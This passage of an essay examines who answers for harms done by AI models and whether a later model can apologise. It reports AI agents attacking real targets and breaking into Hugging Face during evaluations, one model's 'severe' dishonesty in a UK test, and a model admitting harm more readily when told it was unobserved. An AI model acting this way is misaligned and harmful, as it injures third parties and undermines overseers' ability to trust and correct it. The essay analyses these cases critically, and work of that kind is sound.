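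In September Anthropic published an assessment of the three incidents and a fourth it had since found, but not of the UK test. It had notified everyone affected. It also withdrew part of its July account, which said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thought it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Answerability requires an organisation to correct its explanation when it learns more, and few of the successors in earlier examples would find that easy.

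In the other incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI published details, and Anthropic thanked it for doing so. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company has since made. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and a model must be reviewed before it moves from research to staff use.

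These reforms make it less likely that a model will attack someone else. The UN General Assembly calls such measures guarantees of non-repetition. They do not compensate Hugging Face for any money it lost in the break-in. It is also odd to call the break-in a "warning shot" when addressing Hugging Face, since it was the company attacked.

Developers tend to present a better model as part of their response to harm done by an earlier one. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate matters to anyone the newer models might attack, but the earlier victims would learn more from the reasons for Mythos 5's rate. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* also reports that AISI did not get to test the next model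 before its release. Whatever the reason, the lack of testing prevents a repeat at AISI but also removes an outside check on whether the new model is better.

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test "a severe form of dishonesty". The description is fair, but it is a judgement on the model. A developer can strongly condemn its model without accepting any responsibility itself, as a company can denounce a "rogue employee" whom it trained and sent out.

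### Could a later model apologise?

Suppose one of the claimants complains to Elm 2, and it replies that it is deeply sorry for what it did to her. Chatbots routinely apologise for small mistakes, so she might reasonably take little comfort from the apology.

If Fir has authorised the message, it can be Fir's apology, just as Boeing's chief executive could apologise for Boeing, and Elm 2 only delivers it. It would matter whether Fir's managers knew what Elm 2 was saying and were prepared to act on it. An apology that a model produces because customers rate it more highly, and that Fir's staff have never read, is not Fir's in any sense that should satisfy her.

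An apology on Elm 2's own behalf has a worse problem, even if we set aside doubts about whether a model can be culpable. Taking responsibility creates lasting duties. If the claimant wrote again a month later, the new conversation with Elm 2 would contain no record of the apology unless Fir had supplied one. She couldn't hold Elm 2 to what it had said, or release it from those duties, without Fir's help. Elm 2 also can't open Fir's files by itself, so only Fir can make sure that Elm 2's commitments are kept.

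Sincerity is also hard to judge. After the incidents, Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about what the model had done. It sometimes acknowledged that it might have done real harm, but its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit this when told that no outside observer would see the answer. People often do the reverse and sound sorrier in public than they are. A separate internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, and later admitted under questioning that its reasoning had been biased.

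In these tests each model answered for its own run. There seem to be no published tests of whether a later model accepts or rejects responsibility for what an earlier one did, but one would not be hard to design. Researchers could show Elm 2 the deceptive letters and tell it in different trials that Elm 1, Elm 2 or a rival's model wrote them. They could then compare how often Elm 2 apologised, made excuses or offered to help, and whether its answers changed when Fir's lawyer was asking instead of a claimant. They would also need to know what Fir had taught Elm 2 about its relation to Elm 1, since Hao and Ho found that a model's idea of itself is easy to train.

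When Demir began to doubt himself, he asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code, and it confirmed his suspicions. That confirmation, rather than an apology, was the most useful thing a related model did for him.

### Obligations without a theory of the agent

We might assign a model obligations where that would help, without first deciding what the model is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for its own purposes and can separate into parts. An AI could have a duty to pay for damage, for example, without having a vote or anyone supposing that it is conscious.

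Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore let the victim sue the ship itself, without having to believe that it did wrong, and can seize and sell it if nobody comes forward to pay. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and goes on running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim will find no person to hold responsible, but a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

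For this to work, the agent must have what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable way to identify it, contact it and make it face consequences. Their proposal concerns agents that run for a long time and remember past dealings, not the underlying models. As with the A-corp, the obligations would therefore stay with the agent when Elm 2 replaced Elm 1.

The comparison with ships has two limits. Ships are valuable, so seizing one usually yields some money, while an agent may have an empty account and run on software that anyone can copy for free. A rule would therefore have to require the agent to hold funds or insurance before it started work. Claimants also cannot reach the ship's owner, whereas they can contact Fir at its office or by telephone. Giving Elm 2 obligations of its own while Fir is still in business could help Fir more than the claimants, if Fir then directed every complaint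 to an agent with 500 dollars in its account.

Leibo and colleagues would reply that we should assign obligations only where doing so is useful, and that it would not be useful here. That answer is consistent, but it also means that their approach is most useful when no developer, deployer or buyer is left to ask for repair. Even then, victims can get some money and perhaps a record of what happened, but they can't get an apology, just as a court can't get one from a ship.
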